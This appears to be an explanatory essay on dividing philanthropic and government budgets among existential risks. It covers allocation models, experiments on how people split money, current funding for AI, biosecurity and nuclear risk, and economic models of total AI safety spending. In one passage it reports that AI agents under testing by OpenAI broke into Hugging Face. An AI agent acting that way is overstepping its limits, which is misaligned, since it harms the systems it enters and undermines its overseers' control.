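| All on risk 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.540 |
| All on risk 2 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.475 |

Splitting the budget is best here, even though each extra dollar spent on a risk reduces it by the same amount. As the first risk becomes more survivable, each percentage point cut from the second adds more to the overall chance of survival. But the best split raises that chance by less than one percentage point over an even split, while spending the whole budget on the wrong risk lowers it by 7.5 points.

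Two risks should share the budget only if their ratios differ by less than 1, and the ratios of small risks usually differ by more. On Ord's figures, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI and about a 96.7% chance of surviving engineered pandemics. If the whole budget could cut either risk by one percentage point, the ratios of survival chance to risk reduction would be 90 and 96.7, and AI should get everything. If the budget could cut the pandemic risk by 1.1 points instead, that ratio would fall to 87.9 and pandemics should get everything. No sensible funder would move an entire budget over a tenth of a percentage point, because real projects have diminishing returns. Elga and colleagues accept that linear returns are usually unrealistic and say the model could allow for diminishing ones.

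One of the study's sample problems had disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that real extinction risks are much smaller, so a funder can just add up the reductions in each. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when each survival chance is above 90%. A small improvement to a 90% chance of survival is worth 10% more than the same improvement to a 99% chance, and if the lower chance were 80%, it would be worth 24% more. Adding this correction to the proportional rule would raise AI's share on Ord's figures from 74% to about 75%. The correction matters much more to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than not.

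### What people do with the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people divide money well. In their first experiment, 783 Americans each played the director of an organisation that reduces existential risk and divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much the full budget would reduce its probability. Each person solved six problems from a set of 120.

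The participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if all the money goes to one disaster and about 1.10 if it is split equally among the three. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. That is roughly the difference between dividing money equally among 2.3 disasters and among 2.8.

Participants gave more to risks that money could reduce, as they should have, but too little to those humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple formula to the choices, with one weight for a risk's addressability and one for humanity's chances of surviving it. The weight on addressability was about four-fifths of what the best allocations would require, and the one on survival chances was only about a quarter.

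A second experiment, with 1,289 new participants, tested whether clearer information would help. One group saw the problems described as chances of avoiding disaster. The other was also told how many times the full budget would multiply each chance, so they didn't have to work it out themselves. Neither group did better. The extra figure seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions. The researchers excluded everyone who failed. They suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time.

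The 2,072 participants in the two experiments were members of the public rather than officials or professional funders. The researchers also chose problems whose best answers ranged from an even split to spending everything on one disaster, so the figure of 0.83 is not evidence of how concentrated real spending should be. Participants were wrong to spread the money so evenly when the instructions specified linear returns. With diminishing returns, the same habit would often be a smaller mistake.

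### Why the advice to investors doesn't carry over

People sometimes defend splitting the budget by comparing it to an investment portfolio. An investor who puts everything into one company may be ruined if that company fails, so most investors hold shares in many companies and accept a somewhat lower average return in exchange for less variation. This is reasonable because losing half your savings usually hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

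Existential risk has no such trade-off if the only two outcomes are that humanity survives or that it doesn't. Suppose one grant is certain to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and another has a 10% chance of cutting it by 2 points and otherwise does nothing. The second grant will probably fail, but it cuts the risk by 0.2 points on average, so choosing it makes humanity more likely to survive. Even a funder who hates gambling should therefore choose it.

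A gain on one share in a portfolio can also make up for a loss on another, but surviving a nuclear crisis doesn't make up for an AI catastrophe.

The comparison is more useful when outcomes vary in severity. A funder who also cares about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity might accept a slightly lower chance of human survival to avoid many of them. A foundation might also need some visible successes to keep its donors. That could justify a few safe grants, but only if keeping the donors reduces risk more later.

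### Good reasons to spread the money

The best reason is diminishing returns. Under the proportional rule, even the smallest risk gets something, because the first money spent on it does an unusual amount of good. This assumes that someone can spend it. One commenter on the tractability post, who had studied how people might adapt to extreme heat, could find no organisation working on it that could accept a grant. Funding a neglected risk may first mean paying someone to start an organisation.

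Errors in the estimates are a more complicated reason to diversify. The earlier example of ten equal risks showed the *optimiser's curse*, the tendency for the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high. The curse alone doesn't justify diversifying, though people often conclude that it does. If a funder's estimates are all equally unreliable, correcting them will usually lower the top one without changing the order. With linear returns, all the money should still go to the risk that looked largest.

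The order of the risks can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a funder decides that estimates like Ord's tend to be ten times too high for AI but only twice too high for engineered pandemics. The corrected figures are 1% for AI and 1.7% for pandemics. If she leaves the estimates for nuclear war and climate change alone, the proportional rule now gives pandemics 58% of the budget, AI 35%, and the other two 3.5% each. Another funder might think the AI estimates are too low, because forecasters badly underestimated AI progress, and raise them instead.

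Spreading money across risks can also improve the estimates. A small grant for work on a neglected risk may reveal that the risk is easier to reduce than anyone thought. Spreading money also weakens the incentive to exaggerate. If a funder always gives everything to the risk with the highest estimate, researchers in every field will feel pressure to produce a high one, and the funder will end up choosing whichever field exaggerates most. This can happen without anyone lying, because researchers who believe in their subject may present its most alarming findings.

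People are harder to move between risks than money is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a virologist could do 10 units of good on pandemics but only 2 on AI, while a machine-learning researcher could do 1 unit on pandemics and 15 on AI. Even if AI is the larger problem, the virologist should keep working on pandemics. This matters less over a few decades, because students can choose their field after seeing which risks need more people.

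Moral uncertainty is a different sort of reason, because better evidence about the risks won't remove it. A funder may be unsure how much weight to give future generations. If they count fully, preventing extinction is far more important than preventing a disaster from which humanity recovers. If only people alive today count, the number of deaths matters most, and a disaster that kills a tenth of them matters much more relative to extinction.

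Under *worldview diversification*, the funder divides the budget between such outlooks roughly in proportion to how plausible she finds them, and spends each part according to that outlook. Suppose she puts 60% on the view that she should focus on preventing the death of a tenth of humanity, and 40% on the view that she should focus on preventing extinction. If she divides each part by the proportional rule, using the superforecasters' figures, she would give about 51% of the budget to AI, 41% to nuclear war and 8% to engineered pandemics.

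The main alternative is to weigh each outlook by its stakes as well as its plausibility. If extinction is thousands of times worse than the deaths of a tenth of humanity under the second view, that view will determine nearly the whole allocation even at 40% plausibility, and AI will get about 82% of the budget. Supporters of this approach can fairly say that worldview diversification ignores how much is at stake. Critics reply that an outlook the funder thinks is probably wrong would control almost the whole budget because its stakes are the largest. Philosophers haven't settled the question, but both methods give AI the largest share in this example.

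### The world's portfolio and the next grant

All of these calculations describe how the world as a whole should divide its money, but a single donor's money adds to what others have already spent. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* therefore advises donors to give only to the cause that is most underfunded compared with the ideal portfolio, rather than copy that portfolio on a small scale.

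Suppose, again with invented figures, that the world spends $10 billion a year on Ord's four risks, and that returns are logarithmic and tractability equal:

| Risk | Ideal spending | Invented actual spending | Actual as a share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $7.39 billion | $6 billion | 81% |
| Engineered pandemics | $2.46 billion | $3.6 billion | 146% |
| Nuclear war | $74 million | $50 million | 68% |
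| Climate change | $74 million | $350 million | 474% |

AI has by far the largest funding gap, $1.39 billion compared with $24 million for nuclear war. But a donor with $1 million should give all of it to work on nuclear war, even though that risk deserves less than 1% of the world's spending on existential risks. Current spending on nuclear war is the smallest share of what it should be, and a dollar does 20% more good there than on AI.

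The advantage lasts only until another $10 million has gone to preventing nuclear war. After that, a dollar does equal good on either risk, and new money should be split between AI and nuclear war in a ratio of 100 to 1. A foundation with $3 billion to give should put about $2.96 billion toward AI risk and $40 million toward preventing nuclear war. Small donors need to check what the others are giving for the same reason. If a thousand of them each gave $1 million to prevent nuclear war, most of their money would have done more good elsewhere.

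The advice also depends on whose spending the donor counts. The post simplifies the problem by assuming that money from outside the effective altruism movement has a negligible net effect. That assumption is hard to defend where governments are large funders, because a risk that looks neglected within the movement may already receive plenty of public money. Timing can also change the answer. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that funders should favour risks that might arrive early, other things being equal.

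## How are money, researchers and institutions divided today?

A donor who wants to fund the most underfunded risk has to know what others are spending on each one. Spending on AI risk has grown so quickly that figures from 2024 are badly out of date.

### Money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it published in September 2026, reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

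Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, while its AI commitments more than doubled, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so AI's share grew. But a commitment can cover several years of spending. The 2026 grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. If the $1 billion includes the full value of such grants, much of the money will be spent in later years.

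Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders, including Manifund itself, a platform where donors pick projects. The bulletin's figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total and is expected to supply 54% of the 2026 total.

The 2026 total is uncertain. It includes $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, a target from a hiring page it has since taken down. The $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is the most it plans to give across all its causes, including animal welfare. Another $250 million is Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation hadn't published a list of these grants by November 2026, and the programme they come from also covers AI's effects on young people. Without these three amounts, the total would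 still be about $1.3 billion, more than twice the 2025 figure. The total also counts some money twice, because some of the funders give to each other.

Coefficient Giving gives much less to biosecurity than to AI. It committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. In 2025 it gave about $5.40 to AI for every dollar it gave to biosecurity. Spending in proportion to risk would mean a ratio of 3 to 1 on Ord's estimates and 38 to 1 on the superforecasters' medians for extinction, so the actual ratio lies between the two. These figures cover only one funder, and governments spend far more on pandemics than any foundation does.

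Philanthropy for nuclear risk is smaller still, and it lost one of its main supporters. The MacArthur Foundation had been giving about $20 million a year since 2015 (Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*). It wanted the world to stop producing material that can be used in weapons and to eliminate existing stockpiles by 2025. Its board decided that "there was no longer a line of sight" to that goal (Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*). The foundation promised a last $30 million over three years and closed its nuclear programme in 2023 (Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*).

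The board accepted that its grantees had made a difference in many areas of nuclear policy. It left because the programme would miss an extremely ambitious target. Missing such a target is weak evidence about whether smaller nuclear projects reduce the risk of war. The board's stated reason was also unrelated to AI.

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that the remaining funding gap in nuclear security was about $5 million a year after counting new funders such as Longview, and still called the field highly neglected. Total giving had already started to fall, from a peak of $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to annual figures quoted in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site. These totals may overstate the fall in actual spending if they count a large grant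 entirely in the year a foundation approves it.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announces grants of $300,000 to $800,000 each to twenty organisations. Carnegie, which describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, has given about $180 million to reduce nuclear dangers since 1983. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million, to a new research organisation called Resolution.

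| What is counted | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: grants by the listed funders | 2025 | About $570 million | Manifund, added up |
| AI: expected grants by thirteen funders, with some double counting | 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Manifund, added up |
| AI: one funder's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving |
| The same | 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
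| The same, expected | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving |
| Biosecurity: the same funder's grants | 2024 | $30 million | Coefficient Giving |
| The same | 2025 | $65 million | Coefficient Giving |
| The same, up to September | 2026 | Over $150 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Nuclear: all recorded philanthropy | 2021 | $27.2 million | *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* |
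| Nuclear: one round of grants | 2026 | $8.2 million | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| AI safety: full-time workers or the equivalent | 2025 | About 1,100 | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |

The world invests well over a trillion dollars a year in clean energy and other climate measures, hundreds of times the expected total for AI risk. Most of the climate money goes to solar farms, power lines and electric cars, which earn a return for their owners, and some of it would be spent even if nobody worried about warming. The AI total is mainly grants for research, training and policy work. A fairer comparison would include only work on the extreme climate outcomes that might cause a global catastrophe, which is a small part of climate spending.

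The philanthropic totals for nuclear and biological risks also leave out what governments spend on weapons inspectors, guarded storage, disease surveillance and vaccines. The totals for AI exclude safety spending by governments and AI companies.

### People and papers

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. The same author's 2022 count was 300 in technical research and 100 in other work. The true number is probably higher, because readers pointed out organisations that the analysis had missed.

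AI safety funding is now growing faster than the workforce. The workforce took three years to grow by a factor of 2.75, while the funding expected for 2026 is more than three times that of 2025. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is staff time. By Manifund's estimates, the thirteen funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety grants, so each full-time position would be responsible for about $13 million in 2026.

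Research on catastrophic risk in general is a much smaller field. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) searched a database of academic work for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and grouped the 3,437 results by how many references they shared. Removing unrelated documents, such as those that used "existential risk" for a threat to one patient or one industry, left 1,105 in ten clusters. Output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

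In a typical year, around a quarter of the publications focus on AI. Climate change is a close second, and AI comes up to some extent in nearly every other cluster. Nuclear war has no cluster. By contrast, 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the UN's digital library concerned nuclear war, according to a study that Jehn and colleagues cite.

Scholars had been studying nuclear war for decades before anyone used the term "global catastrophic risk", and they still publish in their own journals under their own terms, so the search can miss their work. Jehn and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the lack of work on ecosystem collapse. The search therefore shows how a small group of researchers who think about many risks divide their attention, not how much is known about each risk. It also misses any AI safety paper that doesn't use either search phrase.

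Researchers' attention may shift quickly. In 2020, publications on pandemics rose while those in every other cluster fell or stayed level, perhaps because researchers had switched to COVID-19.

Within computer science, AI safety has grown from almost nothing to a small but noticeable share of research. One count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. It classified 0.3% of the 2019 papers as AI safety, compared with 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. The boundaries of the field are fuzzy, and the count leaves out reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

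Much of this research would also interest ordinary developers. The largest group, 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only nine are about AI control, which aims to prevent a system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a verifiable link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated field, so counting only the dedicated organisations would miss much of the effort on AI safety.

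### An organisation that chose AI

80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as possible. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also researched careers in areas such as pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming. It announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put nearly all new effort into helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well.

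80,000 Hours gave several reasons for focusing on AI. It said AI companies might plausibly build AGI soon, "within the next decade" according to its website and by 2030 according to its post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It also said people could still influence how that happened, because governments hadn't yet settled the laws and norms. Relatively little work had been done on the risks, and 80,000 Hours didn't have enough staff to cover AI well along with everything else.

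The organisation acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected, because it would do little or no research on careers outside AI. Old articles would stay online but might be harder to find, and the job board would become more selective about other roles. It suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security. Staff would judge work by how much it helped AI go better, rather than how closely it was related to AI, so they could still advise a biologist on pandemics that AI might make easier to cause.

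One reader replied that the organisation should set up a separate one for AI and keep at least a small version of the existing one. The reader argued that it had taken thirteen years to build its reputation and search rankings, and that newer projects couldn't replace it quickly. The reader also argued that short AI timelines make specialists in other risks more important. If transformative AI is five years away, people who work on nuclear risk need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast.

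A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that the organization might still create a second website, but that the real decision was how to use its existing staff and site. The site didn't reflect how urgent the staff thought AI was. The staff member conceded that 80,000 Hours might lose some of its usual audience, which could even reduce its effect on AI.

Another worry was that the organisation would lose credibility for years if AI stalled at an impressive but manageable level. That risk is real, but if AGI did arrive by 2030, an organisation that had expected it and still spent those years on other subjects would have missed its best chance to help.

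Another critic complained that 80,000 Hours was in effect treating the comparison between causes as settled. Arden Koehler replied for the organisation that people trying to do good have always needed to aim at some intermediate outcome. That is true, but such aims need checking, and the staff promised to look for signs that the plan was failing and to review their goals after 2025.

One of their premises, that little is being done about AI risk, has become harder to defend now that expected funding has tripled in a year. This may not matter much for a careers service, which exists to fix the kind of shortage of people that Coefficient Giving describes.

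The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants since 2017, went through a similar change in August 2026, when the organisation that ran it replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. According to Manifund, the outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work, so a new view of the risks wasn't the only cause.

### Combined and dedicated institutions

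Jehn and colleagues point out that most government agencies deal with particular hazards, and few are responsible for catastrophic risk as a category. For example, a health ministry prepares for epidemics and a nuclear regulator inspects reactors. A government that sets up an AI institute is therefore treating AI much as it treats other dangers.

The clearest example of a combined approach in government comes from the United States, where the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led to RAND's 2024 assessment of AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. An advantage of such a study is that one team asks the same questions about every hazard. But the 2024 assessment examined the risks mainly from an American point of view, and a survey of six hazards can't examine any of them in depth. RAND's 2025 study of whether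 AI could cause extinction had a much narrower scope and went into more detail.

National risk registers are a more common kind of combined assessment. They list the emergencies a government might face and usually rate each for likelihood and impact. Many countries leave out global catastrophes, and Jehn and colleagues cite research showing that the usual charts can hide how much worse these would be than other emergencies. If a register's top category starts at 1,000 deaths, a flood that kills 1,000 people gets the same impact score as human extinction. Registers also tend to cover only the next few years, which makes it easy to leave out a technology that is still developing.

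The Doomsday Clock reduces all the dangers to a single time, which is memorable, and newspapers around the world report each change. In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York noted that the *Bulletin*'s recent warnings include nuclear risk and disruptive technologies among the things bringing humanity closer than ever to disaster. But the clock has no unit of risk, so an official can't tell from a move of a few seconds how much the risk has grown, or whether the next million dollars should go to arms control or AI.

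Researchers who study several risks together have also produced practical plans. Since about 2015, one group has studied how to feed people after any disaster that ruins harvests worldwide. Jehn and colleagues report that its main recommendations include keeping food trade open, improving storage, and learning how to introduce new food sources quickly.

Dedicated AI institutions have done work that no institution combining AI with other existential risks has done. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests leading companies' models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. It also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is working with two government research funders on AI Forge, a programme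 that offers universities about $1.5 million per project (Manifund).

Private organisations do similar work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Coefficient Giving, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped with an independent investigation. Investigators of such incidents have to understand how AI agents behave and communicate, and an office that covers six hazards probably employs few people who do.

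AI also has its own scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition came out in January 2025 with the support of about 30 countries. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. The report is modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose regular reviews give governments a common account of the science. Jehn and colleagues recommend similar reports for catastrophic risk as a whole, which they think could bring together findings from separate areas of research.

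The United Nations has addressed existential risks as a group and AI separately, with different results. In 2024 its members adopted the Pact for the Future, which mentions existential risks and calls for better global governance of long-term risks. In 2025, Jehn and colleagues described much of this as still at the planning stage. An agreement attached to the pact called for a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly set one up in August 2025. Perhaps states can agree more easily on who should sit on a panel about one technology than on who should be responsible for every possible disaster.

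The panel has 40 members and is supposed to publish a report every year. It covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, but only outside the military, so it can't examine the use of AI in nuclear command, one of the most direct links between two catastrophic risks. Others have to do that work, and small grants currently fund part of it. For example, a $400,000 Carnegie grant pays for a programme that teaches nuclear policy and AI specialists about each other's fields.

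The dedicated bodies also don't rank AI against other dangers. An AI institute can tell a finance ministry that a model has become better at helping people make pathogens, but it has no particular expertise in whether the ministry should spend its next £10 million on testing models or detecting outbreaks.

### Is AI risk still neglected?

Among philanthropists, AI is no longer neglected compared with nuclear war. In 2025, the thirteen funders gave AI safety about 21 times the last recorded annual total for nuclear philanthropy, and the ratio for 2026 may be close to 70. But most of the money for preventing nuclear war comes from governments. If government spending is counted at just $1 billion a year, a deliberately low figure for illustration, the 2026 ratio falls to less than 2.

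Whether a ratio of 2 is too low depends on which risk estimates are used. AI would be very neglected by Ord's ratio of 100, and somewhat neglected by the superforecasters' ratio of 5 for extinction. AI would already be getting more than its share by their forecasts for the death of a tenth of humanity.

Even $1.85 billion is less than 1% of what goes into building and running AI systems, since the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because some of those data centres do ordinary computing and the companies also fund their own safety research. Safety looks less neglected in the research literature, where it accounts for 8.3% of conference papers. This may be partly because an interpretability paper can use a small model, while building the most capable systems requires an enormous number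 of chips.

The gap matters less if safety methods developed on one model also work on the next.

For a donor deciding where to give next, changes since 2025 may matter more than either comparison. If returns are logarithmic, tripling the money for AI risk cuts the value of the next dollar to about a third. Coefficient Giving is expanding anyway, partly because its staff now think transformative AI could arrive sooner. They also expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be ready to use the money. They argue that a dollar given now is worth more to a new organisation than one given in two years, because hiring and planning take time.

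## How much is it worth spending on AI risk in total?

The rules for dividing a budget don't determine how large it should be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) addresses that question by applying to AI a method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution.

These agencies value preventing one expected death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying is worth $1,000 to the average person. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

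The calculation counts only people who are alive now. Many arguments for reducing existential risk appeal to the trillions of people who might live in the future, and someone who gives those people no weight can ignore such arguments. This one is harder for them to ignore, because a 1% chance of extinction is also a 1% chance of their own death. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have made the same point about catastrophes in general.

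His benchmark is COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. But he concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

### The formula

Spending is at its best level when the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as it would if people consumed it. In Jones's model, this happens when:

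*s / (1 − s) = r × p × v*

The share of income spent on reducing the risk is *s*, so the left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. The responsiveness, *r*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is *p*, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

In a cautious example, he assumes a responsiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

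His full model drops the fixed responsiveness and assumes that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, a 1% risk arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

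| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

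More effective spending can lower the best total, as in the 12.5% case, because a smaller sum then does most of the job.

In some cases the best amount is nothing. Under Jones's rough test, spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the value of removing all of that risk. At the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

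### A problem with the percentages

These shares look too high. At 15.8%, someone with an income of $85,000 would pay about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the ten years. But by Jones's own figures, removing a 1% risk completely is worth only $100,000, and this spending removes a third of it.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model seems to measure spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years, which makes life ten times too valuable compared with the spending. If both are measured in years, 15.8% is the right answer for a risk of about 10%, not 1%. With a 1% risk and the model's other baseline assumptions, even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best spending is zero.

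The spending justified by the cautious example shrinks as well. It comes to 1.8% of a *single* year's consumption, or 0.18% a year for ten years. For the United States, 0.18% is still about $34 billion a year, about 18 times what the philanthropic funders described earlier expect to give in 2026.

The cautious example therefore supports spending $34 billion a year, while the full model supports spending nothing, though both assume the same risk. They differ because the cautious example assumes that money spent at that level reduces the risk more than the full model's curve allows.

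### How much safety money can buy

Jones based his figures for effectiveness on what seemed plausible, not on measurements. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about his results, asked what Jones had assumed about how much risk each dollar removes, and added that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, put two question marks next to the responsiveness of 0.01. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

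An easier question is how effective a given programme would have to be to justify its cost. Suppose the United States spent $10 billion a year for ten years. Jones values a life at $7.5 million when the risk arrives, because people will be ten years older by then. With 340 million Americans, the programme would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points, from 1% to 0.996%. His curve implies a cut of about 0.001 points, which isn't enough. Someone who thinks the first $100 billion would reduce the risk by four times that much should support the programme, and no existing evidence could prove them wrong.

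Such large sums may also be impossible to spend usefully. Spending 15.8% of American GDP would be about $4.6 trillion a year, or over $4 billion for each of the roughly 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025. Even $34 billion would be about $31 million each. The model does not limit how quickly a field can hire and train people, and the largest funder already says it is short of staff.

This objection is weaker if the cost takes the form of lost output. Most of the 4% in the pandemic was lost economic activity, which required no researchers. A government could likewise slow AI development and give up some of the growth it would have brought. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect development in some way, so it may be a mistake to choose safety spending separately from how much AI to build. In the model in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)*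 (2025), people can also decline to build transformative AI, and in some cases they should.

### Is extinction as bad as the deaths added together?

The $10 million price comes from cases in which some people die and the rest survive. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees with Jones that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk, but she doubts that this price, which she tested on the case of asteroids, reflects what people will pay to prevent extinction.

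She roughly estimates that American work on deflecting asteroids cost at most $3 billion and cut the chance of a collision wiping out the country's population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at around $0.75 million each, a tenth of Jones's figure. If $0.75 million were the right value for a life, the $10 billion programme would have to cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.004.

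But past government spending is a poor guide to what governments should spend. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether spending on very unlikely events is high enough. They would find it harder with AI, where experts' estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

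She also asks who would pay. Making cars safer mostly saves a country's own citizens, but preventing extinction would save everyone at that country's expense, so each government has a reason to wait for another to act. Also, if the United States slowed its AI development, other countries might speed up theirs to take the business, which would cancel some of the benefit.

### Why catastrophes can't be costed one at a time

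*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when programmes to reduce different risks are large, it can be wrong for a government to fund them all, even if each one is worth more than it costs when assessed separately.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes, each of which would halve consumption, are certain to happen at a known future date unless someone prevents them. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Preventing both costs 35% and then 35% of what is left. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor.

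| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent either catastrophe alone, since having 0.6 now and 0.3 later also gives a welfare of −5. Each programme costs 35%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But people would give up only 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% we get by adding the two figures. Once they have paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth 33% of their remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs. They therefore do best to prevent only one.

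Preventing the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, preventing catastrophe A is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing B or C is worth 37.5% and costs 20% each. A government that could prevent only one should choose A, and preventing all three is better than preventing A alone. The best choice, though, is to prevent B and C but not A, because A's high cost makes everything else harder to afford.

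The effect depends on how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. The ordinary test would work if losing half their consumption reduced rich and poor people's welfare by the same amount. It also works for a few small programmes, but not for many. Using the same measure of welfare as in the table, Martin and Pindyck calculate that if there were many dangers, and preventing each one cost 1.5% of consumption and was worth 2%, people should prevent only about 17 of them.

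### Does this apply to extinction?

The 2015 model is about catastrophes that make survivors poorer. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 33% to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only danger, and 40% if the other were going to happen as well. They would pay more in the second case because the other catastrophe would leave them poorer, which makes whatever they can save more valuable.

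Extinction has the opposite effect, as in the model by Elga and colleagues. If there is a 10% chance that a pandemic kills everyone first, surviving AI is worth 10% less, because there may be nobody left to benefit.

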